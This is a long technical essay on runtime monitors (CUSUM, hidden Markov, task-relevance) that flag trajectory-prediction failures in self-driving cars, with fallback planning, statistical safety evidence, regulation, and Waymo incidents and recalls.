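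A more direct approach is to train a classifier on scenes where the predictor made large errors. Wang and colleagues describe a comparison in which this simple method beat ensembles and several others. However, the failures in the training set have to resemble the ones the classifier will meet, and a team with almost no recordings of deer can't supply enough failures involving deer.

*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) tests a predictor on the current road user without waiting for the future. It trains an extra decoder to forecast the second half of the observed track from the first. The car already has the second half, so it can calculate the error immediately. The warning score is the size of the gradient of that error, which is roughly how much the network's internal values would have to change to fit what happened. This score reached an AUROC of 71%, while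 the error alone reached 51%, which is close to chance.

Those figures come from Shifts, a dataset whose test scenes include new cities and new kinds of weather. A density method scored 56.8% there, and ensembles of five models scored 51% to 52%. However, recognising a new city does not establish that a forecast is wrong, and the nuScenes comparison shows that a new city may barely affect the errors. The method also relies on five seconds of tracked motion, which is not available for a child who has just stepped out.

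A monolithic end-to-end model may have no forecasts to check, but the candidate paths it generates for the car can still be compared. *EnDfuser*, the model in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), generates 128 candidate paths at once. Taking the spread of their speeds into account when planning raised its driving score on one simulated benchmark by 1.7%.

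### The cumulative-sum test

Of these signals, only recent errors directly measure whether forecasts are failing. However, a single large error may be noise, and an average over a long period reacts slowly. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) adds up evidence from successive errors and raises an alarm when there is enough. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) applied it to motion prediction.

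Let $f$ be the probability density of the error in ordinary driving and $g$ its density in an unfamiliar situation. The evidence from one error $e_t$ is $\log\big(g(e_t)/f(e_t)\big)$, which is positive when the error fits $g$ better. The test keeps a running sum and never lets it fall below zero, because otherwise a long quiet drive would build up a credit that a later failure had to use up first:

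$$W_t = \max\left(0,\; W_{t-1} + \log\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}\right)$$

Suppose both densities are normal with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and with means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$. The logarithm then simplifies to

$$\log\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)} = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma^2}\left(e_t - \frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2}\right)$$

Dividing by the constant factor in front leaves a test that needs only one addition per step:

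$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - k), \qquad k = \frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2}, \qquad \text{alarm when } S_t > h$$

If errors average 0.5 m in ordinary situations and 2 m in unfamiliar ones, then $k = 1.25$ m. With $h = 2$ m, the alarm goes off at the third large error.

| Forecast scored | Error (m) | Error minus $k$ (m) | $S$ (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last ordinary one | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0 |
| First large error | 2.0 | +0.75 | 0.75 |
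| Second | 2.0 | +0.75 | 1.50 |
| Third | 2.0 | +0.75 | 2.25, alarm |

Doubling $h$ would delay the alarm to the sixth large error but make false alarms much rarer. In theory, the average time between false alarms is at least $e^b$ steps, where $b = h(\mu_1-\mu_0)/\sigma^2$. For $\sigma = 0.5$ m, $b$ is 12 and the bound is about 163,000 steps, or four and a half hours at ten steps a second. For $\sigma = 1$ m, $b$ is 3 and the bound is two seconds. This bound assumes independent errors. One-second forecasts made a tenth of a second apart cover nearly the same second, so one unusual movement makes several consecutive forecasts inaccurate, and false alarms will probably be more frequent in practice.

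The bigger problem for sudden events is that a car must wait a second to score a one-second forecast. Suppose a child steps out and the predictor makes ten forecasts a second, all wrong by 2 m. The first score arrives after one second and the alarm after 1.2 seconds, when a car at 17 mph has travelled 9 m. If the Waymo car in Santa Monica braked at 7 m/s², it hit the girl about 0.7 seconds after it began to brake, before such a monitor could have scored any forecast. Scoring only the first part of each forecast helps little, because someone who accelerates at 3 m/s² is only 1.5 cm away from a constant-velocity forecast after a tenth of a second, and measurement noise would hide that difference. Wang and colleagues also consider past errors to come too late for a car to act in advance.

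Persistent errors, by contrast, can trigger the alarm in time to brake. In Tempe, the software treated the woman as static from 5.2 to 3.9 seconds before impact. If she was walking at 1.4 m/s, each one-second forecast in that period was off by 1.4 m and would have added 0.15 m to $S$. At ten forecasts a second, the alarm would have come about 2.9 seconds before impact, 0.8 seconds before the last moment to brake within Uber's limits. This assumes that the monitor kept the positions that the predictor discarded.

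### Mode-Aware CUSUM and the hidden Markov monitor

Forecast errors also rise in ordinary traffic. Guo and Su found that the errors fall into a low mode and a high mode, with the high mode accounting for 6% to 42% of errors, depending on the predictor and dataset. A detector with a single threshold therefore either gives false alarms downtown or reacts late on the motorway, depending on which setting it was tuned for. Their Mode-Aware CUSUM estimates the current mode from each new error, compares the error with what is normal for that mode, and adjusts the threshold to the recent spread of errors in that mode.

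They tested it with two predictors on nuScenes, NGSIM's highway recordings and ApolloScape's recordings of dense urban traffic. To create unusual scenes with a known starting time, they altered the observed tracks from a set moment onward. An algorithm searched for physically possible changes that made the forecasts worse.

In simulated error sequences that switched between modes in a way Guo and Su consider close to real driving, the detection delay fell from 18.7 steps with ordinary CUSUM to 11.2. The average time between false alarms rose from about 1,200 steps to 2,200. At ten steps a second, each monitored road user would still trigger a false alarm about every four minutes.

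Most of the tests gave the monitor the distribution of errors in the unusual scenes beforehand, which a real car would not have. In a separate comparison, the detection delay was 8.2 steps with that knowledge and 12.4 without it. nuScenes labels two positions a second, so 12.4 steps is more than six seconds. The false-alarm rate in that comparison was about 0.035, which by the paper's definition means one false alarm every 29 steps.

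The classical proof that CUSUM is optimal assumes that both error distributions are known and that the ordinary one never changes. The version for unknown situations assumes that the new errors are the old ones shifted upward by at least a chosen amount. Guo and Su leave the guarantees for switching modes to a companion paper.

Guo and Su's next monitor, in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026), describes the switching with a hidden Markov model. The model assumes that an unobserved state, either low or high error, changes at random with fixed probabilities and determines how large the errors tend to be. The fitted chance of a switch was 0.15 per step for cars following each other on a highway and 0.91 in crowded pedestrian zones.

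The monitor collects 50 errors and pairs each with the one before, so it can detect changes in the switching pattern as well as in the errors' size. It measures how far these pairs lie from those of ordinary driving, subtracts a small allowance and adds the result to a running sum, as CUSUM does. To create the unusual scenes, Guo and Su shifted points in the observed tracks by an average of 0.5 m and at most 1 m. This raised the predictors' average displacement error from 1.17 m to 2.89 m.

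| Dataset | AUROC, Mode-Aware CUSUM | AUROC, 2026 monitor | False alarms at 95% detection, Mode-Aware CUSUM | False alarms at 95% detection, 2026 monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NGSIM | 88% | 93% | 36% | 24% |
| nuScenes | 82% | 89% | 43% | 31% |
| ApolloScape | 77% | 84% | 51% | 39% |

At the same false alarm rate, the detection delay was 17.5 steps, compared with 26.9 for Mode-Aware CUSUM. The paper gives the mean time between false alarms for this test as about 2, presumably on a base-10 logarithmic scale, which would mean about 100 steps. When the monitors had no information about the unusual errors, a simple CUSUM with a well-chosen shift did just as well (16.4 steps against 16.7).

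The paper proves an upper limit on the average delay and shows that the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold. Both results assume that errors follow a hidden Markov model, that the developer has measured ordinary errors accurately, and that the unusual errors differ from them by more than the allowance. The new situation also has to last. The proof covers a monitor that decides once per block of 50 errors. However, the reported delays are shorter than a block, so the experiments may have used the sliding window that the paper mentions elsewhere.

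Neither study includes an animal, a piece of debris or a person stepping into the road. The altered tracks belong to familiar road users, and the alterations were designed to cause large errors, which are what these monitors detect. The results show that the monitors detect a lasting rise in error, but they don't show how often a real unexpected event causes one.

### Most alarms would be false

Suppose one scene in 10,000 is anomalous, and a monitor detects 99% of anomalous scenes while raising a false alarm in 1% of ordinary ones. The share of alarms that are right is

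$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.99}{0.0001 \times 0.99 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.98\%$$

In a million scenes, the monitor catches 99 of the 100 anomalies and raises 9,999 false alarms. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.01% for half its alarms to be right. At the 2026 monitor's rates on nuScenes, about one alarm in 3,300 would be right.

A high AUROC can hide frequent false alarms. Mode-Aware CUSUM reached an AUROC of 93% with one predictor, but the area under its precision–recall curve, roughly the average share of alarms that were correct across thresholds, was only 0.11. Fear of false alarms can lead a company to weaken the car's response, as Uber did when it suppressed emergency braking for one second.

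Requiring two monitors to agree would greatly reduce false alarms if their mistakes were independent. Together, two monitors with the rates above would raise false alarms in 0.01% of ordinary scenes and still catch 98% of anomalies, so about half of their joint alarms would be correct. Monitors that share sensors and training data will make many of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

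A monitor can also ignore errors that don't endanger the car. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that is predicted to stay in its lane but turns. The error matters if the car turns into the ego vehicle's lane, but turning away improves the planner's situation. The paper's monitor calculates the planner's cost, such as how close a collision would be, for each of $M$ sampled futures. In its strictest form, it raises an alarm when the actual cost is at least as high as all $M$ of these costs. It runs in under 0.1 milliseconds.

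An anomaly here is an actual cost in the top share $p$ of the costs the predictor considered possible. The strictest form of the monitor raises an alarm only when the actual cost exceeds all $M$ sampled costs, and its chance of a false alarm is at most $(1-p)^M$. With $p = 5\%$ and $M = 100$, that limit is 0.6%, but the limit on the chance of missing an anomaly is 99.4%, because the two always add up to 100%. The guarantee is therefore useful for only one kind of mistake at a time, although the monitor outperformed the rival methods in the paper's tests. Even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, the actual cost would exceed all 100 samples by chance about once in 101 checks, so most alarms still need a mild response after filtering by relevance.

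### What the car can do after an alarm

Guo and colleagues suggested returning control to a human driver. This is unlikely to work for an event that lasts a second or two, and a robotaxi has no driver. The car therefore needs to respond on its own, preferably in a way that does little harm when the alarm is false.

An early design skipped the alarm altogether. In *Long-Tail Prediction Uncertainty Aware Trajectory Planning for Self-driving Vehicles*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2022) ran ten predictors in parallel and judged each possible path $\tau$ by the worst of their forecasts:

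$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau}\; \max_{n}\; C(\tau, \hat{Y}_n)$$

Here $C$ is the planner's cost, which is infinite for a collision, and $\hat{Y}_n$ is the forecast of model $n$. The planner drives almost normally when the models agree, but when they disagree, it has to avoid a collision under every model's forecast.

In a simulated left turn across traffic, the share of plans without a collision rose from 98.09% to 99.65%, while the average speed fell from 6.89 to 5.63 m/s. Speed barely changed in the most common situations. With two models instead of ten, the planner achieved almost three-quarters of the safety gain and reduced speed by only 3%. However, Zhou and colleagues tested on reconstructions of the situations in the training data, so even the rare ones were not new. If all ten models forecast that a deer will stand still, a planner that prepares for the worst of their forecasts will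 not prepare for the deer to move.

In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026), better-calibrated uncertainty estimates raised the success rate of a planner moving among pedestrians but moderately increased its path lengths and travel times.

A car can also replace the learned forecast. Wang and colleagues describe systems that switch to a constant-velocity predictor, and others that blend the learned forecast with a rule-based one, weighting each by the evidence for it. This is sensible for a towed pickup, but it would not help with a person standing still at the kerb, because the planner then needs bounds on where the person could go.

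Newer designs prepare the fallback in advance. The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* accepts a new plan only if a safe fallback path will still exist at the next step. Otherwise it follows the fallback it already has. The car therefore always has a safe path if it starts with one and never underestimates the area others could reach. In practice, the planner assumes that others obey traffic rules, but a deer or a running child may not.

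Many fallbacks end in a minimal risk condition, such as a stop on the shoulder. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reviews these methods and notes that it is still hard to verify that a high-speed emergency stop will meet the abstract rules. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a milder fallback, in which the car keeps following its lane and slows down. The driving system in *AutoAgent0* brakes when it finds no path that passes its checks, but the braking itself does not have to pass them, even though braking hard on a motorway with a lorry close behind could be the more dangerous choice.

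*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) gives the robot four fallbacks to try in order: stop safely, back up to a state with acceptable options, search again for a plan, and call a human operator. The paper recommends reporting how often the robot uses each fallback alongside the collision rate, because a robot that stays safe only by repeatedly stopping is of little use. For a self-driving car, these frequencies would also show how much false alarms disrupt driving in ordinary traffic.

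*Physical AI* (2026) warns that a fault in shared sensors or models can make the monitor and the fallback fail together. If the lidar misses a dark animal at night, the predictor has no track, the monitor has no errors to add up, and the fallback planner treats the lane as empty. Developers therefore have to test each part separately and also test the whole chain with the same input missing.

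## Judging whether the evidence is enough for public roads

Once a developer has tested the predictor, the monitor and the fallback, someone has to decide whether the results justify driving on public roads. Miles driven without a serious crash, the most obvious evidence, prove little about rare obstacles, so developers combine them with simulation and staged tests. After release, developers and regulators keep looking for dangers that the tests missed.

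### What event-free miles can show

Suppose a fleet drives $n$ miles without a particular event, such as hitting a person who steps out from behind a van. If such events occur independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of having none is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

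To show that the event's rate is below one per 10 million miles, the fleet must drive about 30 million miles without the event. If the event happens once, the requirement rises to about 47 million miles, and if it happens twice, to 63 million.

*Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system* (Victor, Kusano and colleagues) reported no injuries in a million miles without a human driver. The upper bound on the injury rate was therefore one per 333,000 miles. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) cites estimates equivalent to one police-reported injury collision per 1.8 million miles of human driving. Waymo's record was compatible with an injury rate more than five times the human rate. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have had a 57% chance of causing no injuries over the same distance.

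The bound also holds only if the system stays the same. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks. Each version then covers only 12 million miles, so even with a perfect record, the bound for a single version cannot fall below one per 4 million miles. Most updates leave most behaviour unchanged, so discarding all earlier miles is too strict. But an update can also introduce a fault, as Cruise found when one introduced the forecasting fault behind its collision with a bus, so earlier miles should not count in full. Rerunning old recordings through the new software can justify carrying over some of them, but deciding how many takes judgement.

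### Why a good overall record is not enough

A fleet can have an excellent crash record and still handle debris badly. Human drivers have about two police-reported crashes per million miles, and debris contributes to about one crash per 60 million miles, less than 1% of the total. A robotaxi fleet with ten times as many debris crashes as human drivers but 80% fewer crashes of every other kind would still have an overall crash rate 72% below the human one.

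Crash statistics can also leave out the relevant harm. One severity measure on Waymo's crash-record page excludes collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and human injury rates do not count pet deaths. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found hundreds of reported incidents, including pets killed and cars entering flooded streets and construction zones. Waymo told CNN that these were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That may well be true, and its low rate of serious-injury crashes may be real, but neither figure measures how often its cars fail when they meet an animal.

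To judge how well a car handles a rare obstacle, an evaluator needs to count encounters instead of miles. If a car has met 30 deer and hit none, the 95% upper confidence bound on its collision rate is still almost 10% per encounter. Robotaxis drive mostly in cities, where even 30 encounters with deer may take a long time to collect.

### ISO 21448 and unknown hazardous situations

ISO 21448, the 2022 international standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise although nothing in the car has broken. For example, it applies when a predictor works as designed but misjudges a towed pickup. A faulty brake sensor falls under a different standard, ISO 26262.

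The standard sorts situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether they make the car behave dangerously. The examples here are illustrative.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Following an ordinary cyclist | A flooded road, after the first incident and before a fix |
| Unknown | An odd vehicle that the car happens to handle well | A pickup towed at an angle, before Waymo's 2023 collisions |

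The developer has to improve the car to handle known hazardous situations or keep it away from them, and must keep searching for unknown ones until it can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 21448 does not prescribe a number of miles or a tolerable crash rate, so the developer has to set and justify its own targets.

A statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate gives the rough chance that the next rare event will be of a new kind. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of rare events seen. In the earlier example with 1,000 equally rare kinds of event, 6.4 million miles produce about 640 events, and about 337 kinds appear exactly once. The estimate is $337/640 \approx 53\%$, so the search for new kinds is far from finished. A developer could calculate this from the log without knowing how many kinds exist, but the estimate covers only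 events that the log records as unusual.

### Combining mileage, simulation and scenario tests

A safety argument, often called a safety case, starts with a broad claim, such as that the car poses no unreasonable risk when animals enter the road. The developer divides this into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. Let $f_s$ be the number of encounters per mile with situation $s$, and $p_s$ the chance that an encounter ends in a collision. The overall collision rate is

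$$R = \sum_s f_s\,p_s + R_{\text{unknown}}$$

where $R_{\text{unknown}}$ covers the situations missing from the list. Road mileage is well suited to estimating $f_s$, even if a human was driving. Simulation and track tests are better suited to estimating $p_s$, because engineers can repeat a dangerous encounter as often as they like.

Suppose a fleet meets a deer in its lane once every 200,000 miles, and its software avoids the deer in all of 500 simulated encounters. Then, with 95% confidence, the chance of a collision per encounter is at most $3/500 = 0.6\%$, and the collision rate is at most one per 33 million miles. Showing this by driving alone would take 100 million miles without hitting a deer.

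The saving depends on how closely the simulated deer resemble real ones. If real deer are ten times as likely as simulated ones to end up in a collision, the bound weakens to one collision per 3.3 million miles, and running more simulations cannot reveal the error. A developer can check the simulator by recreating recorded encounters in it and comparing the results, and can test the braking on a track with a moving dummy.

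| Claim about animals in the road | Suitable evidence | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The car detects them in time | Labelled recordings by day and night | Few species and few individuals |
| The forecast covers what they do next | Recordings of real animals kept out of training | Very few tracks |
| The planner leaves enough room | Closed-loop simulation and track tests | Scripted movement |
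| The list of situations is nearly complete | Fleet mileage | Undetected animals are missing from the logs |

The forecasting claim is currently the hardest to support because few published tests use real animals. A developer without such evidence can still argue that the car is safe if its physical bounds on where an animal could go are wide enough. The developer then has to show that the car slows down when those bounds require it.

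### What the UN, EU and US rules require

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One of the two texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, takes effect through each participating country's own rule-making. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, belongs to a system in which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026 because a notice from the United Nations (2026) had opened a six-month period for objections, which runs until late January 2027.

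Both texts rely more on a safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. The standard is a competent and careful human driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*). The draft global regulation required the system to detect and respond to relevant objects, which presumably include debris, but set no quantitative performance levels (the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A manufacturer therefore has to argue that its car handles a mattress in the road well enough, but the rules don't specify what collision rate would be acceptable.

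These rules are unclear about animals. An annex to Regulation 185 lists animals' behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures, a group concerned with AI's effects on animals, proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the meeting left the proposal for later discussion.

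Another proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, is to list animals and children, including those "under the vehicle carriage", as safety-relevant objects in the guidance that accompanies the rules. That wording would cover a case like KitKat's. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group may propose further amendments until January 2029. The FIA, a motoring federation, regards the rules as a beginning and not as definitive validation of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

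The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles combine performance requirements and tests with documents from the manufacturer. These documents must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk to passengers or other road users in "the relevant scenarios" throughout its lifetime. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system. How well the rules cover rare obstacles depends largely on which scenarios the manufacturer and the authority consider relevant.

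The United States relies more on reports, investigations and recalls after a system is released. No federal rule appears to require automated systems to meet a set level of performance in avoiding animals or debris. In its *Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA asked for comments on the draft UN regulation and how it might affect future US action.

Federal law mainly covers vehicles and leaves drivers' conduct to the states, as Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution explains in Blad (2026), *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. State laws on yielding to pedestrians or stopping for school buses can therefore matter more in practice than any federal rule for automated driving. States also differ in how strictly they supervise companies. California suspended Cruise's permits in 2023 and has recently adopted rules that let police issue citations to operators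 of driverless cars.

### The attentive driver in Santa Monica

If a careful human is the standard, an investigator has to work out what that human would have done. After the Santa Monica collision, Waymo said a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, compared with under 6 mph for its car.

Waymo does not name the model behind this figure in its statement, but it was probably NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"). Scanlon and colleagues, all at Waymo, describe it as a modelled driver who is sober and always looking at the danger, and acknowledge that no real person drives like this. It reacts after accumulating enough surprising evidence, then brakes at up to 8.3 m/s² with a jerk of 30 m/s³.

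NIEON starts with the robotaxi's speed and position, so it tests how well a human would have reacted to the danger, but not whether a human would have approached it in the same way. Scanlon and colleagues state this limit.

The peer-reviewed basis includes a theory of reaction times, published in *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Peer review of that theory does not verify the Santa Monica calculation, and Waymo's statement includes no reaction time, sight distance or braking figures. Separately, Scanlon and colleagues simulated 16 conflicts from real fatal crashes in Arizona. Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10, a small difference in a small sample.

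The published speeds allow a rough reconstruction of the Santa Monica collision. A driver with NIEON's braking who hits the girl at 14 mph starts to brake about 2.1 m before the point of impact, compared with the 3.6 m estimated earlier for the Waymo car. At 17 mph, a car covers the 1.5 m difference in 0.2 seconds, so the result is sensitive to the modelled reaction time. Reacting a tenth of a second earlier or later would change the human driver's impact speed from 14 mph to about 12 or 16 mph.

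Approach speed matters more. In the table, only the speed before the girl comes into view changes, while the modelled human's reactions and brakes stay the same. The calculations are based on her appearing at the same distance and the Waymo car reacting in 0.3 seconds, although values from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds give similar results.

| Human's approach speed | Speed at impact |
| --- | --- |
| 17 mph | 14 mph |
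| 15 mph | About 9 mph |
| 12 mph | No impact |

A human with slower reactions than the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the girl by approaching at 12 mph. This is the main objection to Waymo's comparison. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman argues that the right comparison is with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to the risks of a school drop-off before any child steps out. He acknowledges that outsiders do not know whether the Waymo car had adjusted its driving.

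The NTSB reports that the robotaxi had just turned left from a stop sign, so it may have been going 17 mph in a 25 mph zone because it was still accelerating, rather than out of caution. KQED, however, includes the view that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit near schools while many people do not. A typical driver might well have done worse than the robotaxi, even if a careful one would have done better. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, called on Waymo to release video showing what the child did before she emerged.

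In June 2026, Waymo introduced a newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), which it says can represent how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids getting into conflicts (Waymo, 2026). That ability would address Koopman's objection, but the published tests do not yet do so. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström et al., 2026) compared the model with human behaviour in three situations: a car ahead braking, an oncoming car crossing into the lane, and a car failing to yield at a junction.

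All three involve visible vehicles, and the model starts from the assumption that other drivers follow traffic norms. A child or a deer may not follow them, so the model would need a different starting assumption for each. Waymo does not appear to have published a ReD result for the Santa Monica collision.

### Finding rare situations after release

The Santa Monica case also shows how monitoring works in the United States. Waymo told NHTSA about the collision the same day and five days later filed the report required by the agency's Standing General Order. NHTSA opened its investigation the day it received the report. Its main question was whether the car was cautious enough, which could not be determined from crash statistics.

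The reporting system has gaps. An Arizona bill would have required companies to report near misses, but it failed to advance. No national rule requires companies to report the miles they drive, so outsiders often cannot calculate crash rates.

Companies can find dangerous situations before anyone is hurt, as Waymo's 2026 recall over freeway construction zones shows. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, gives this timeline:

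| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until it has improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
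| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | All vehicles receive new software |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |

The report mentions no collisions. It attributes the events to software that failed to recognise the construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The case is relevant to any rare situation, although neither cause is a failure to forecast another road user's motion. Waymo's measures after the Phoenix events did not prevent the ones in California, where the cars went wrong in a different way, so fixing one version of a problem is weak evidence that the car can handle related versions.

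The events also came in clusters, with 12 of the 13 on two days. This weakens the $3/n$ bound, which assumes independent events. If failures come in groups of six because several cars meet the same closure, the bound applies to the rate of groups. The upper bound on the rate of individual failures is then about $18/n$, so the fleet needs six times as many event-free miles to establish the same limit.

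Software updates do not always fix the problem. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because they could illegally pass stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, said that the violations continued after the update and that it had recorded 23 incidents by late January. Waymo said that none of them had led to a collision and that its cars handled school buses better than human drivers. A comparison with human drivers does not address the district's complaint, because the update was meant to stop the violations.

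### Rapid correction or stricter proof beforehand

The argument for deploying driverless cars early and correcting faults quickly is partly about deaths caused by human drivers. Nearly 40,000 people die on US roads each year, so if driverless cars are safer overall, delaying them until they can handle every rare obstacle may lead to more deaths. Proving safety before deployment also takes a long time. A test fleet of 100 cars averaging 20 mph around the clock would need 1.7 years to drive 30 million miles, and its software would probably change many times in that period. A larger fleet finds rare faults sooner, and Waymo's construction-zone update reached every affected car within two weeks.

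Supporters of stricter proof can point out that the people exposed to a new fault never agreed to take part in a test. Fewer injuries overall are little comfort to someone hit by a car that made a mistake no attentive driver would make. Koopman argues that the public judges safety by individual crashes and will not accept good statistics alone. Because cars in a fleet share software, they can also repeat a mistake before anyone understands it.

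Much of this disagreement depends on how many harmless failures come before a harmful one. Suppose a fault appears once per 10 million miles and injures someone in one of every 50 cases. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would see it about every five weeks, with an 82% chance that the first ten cases injure nobody. The company would probably have time to notice and fix it. If the fault injures someone in half of all cases, there is a 50% chance that the first warning is an injury.

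Relying on fixing errors quickly is much easier to defend when a car enters an empty construction lane at low speed than when a car traveling at 40 mph fails to anticipate a child. It also requires the company to notice errors that cause no harm. A car that passes a row of parked vans too fast records nothing unusual if no child steps out, so the company would have to search its logs for speeds at which the car could not have stopped in time for one.

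A regulator can set different standards for different hazards. It could demand strong evidence about hidden pedestrians before allowing a car to drive at 40 mph past parked vehicles, and let the car drive there more slowly while the company collects that evidence. For deer, it could keep the cars off fast rural roads at night until they had passed tests using the recorded movements of real animals. Such limits reduce the harm from unknown faults, but they also mean the cars take longer to gather the encounters needed to lift the limits, so the company would have to collect some of that evidence with human drivers at the wheel.
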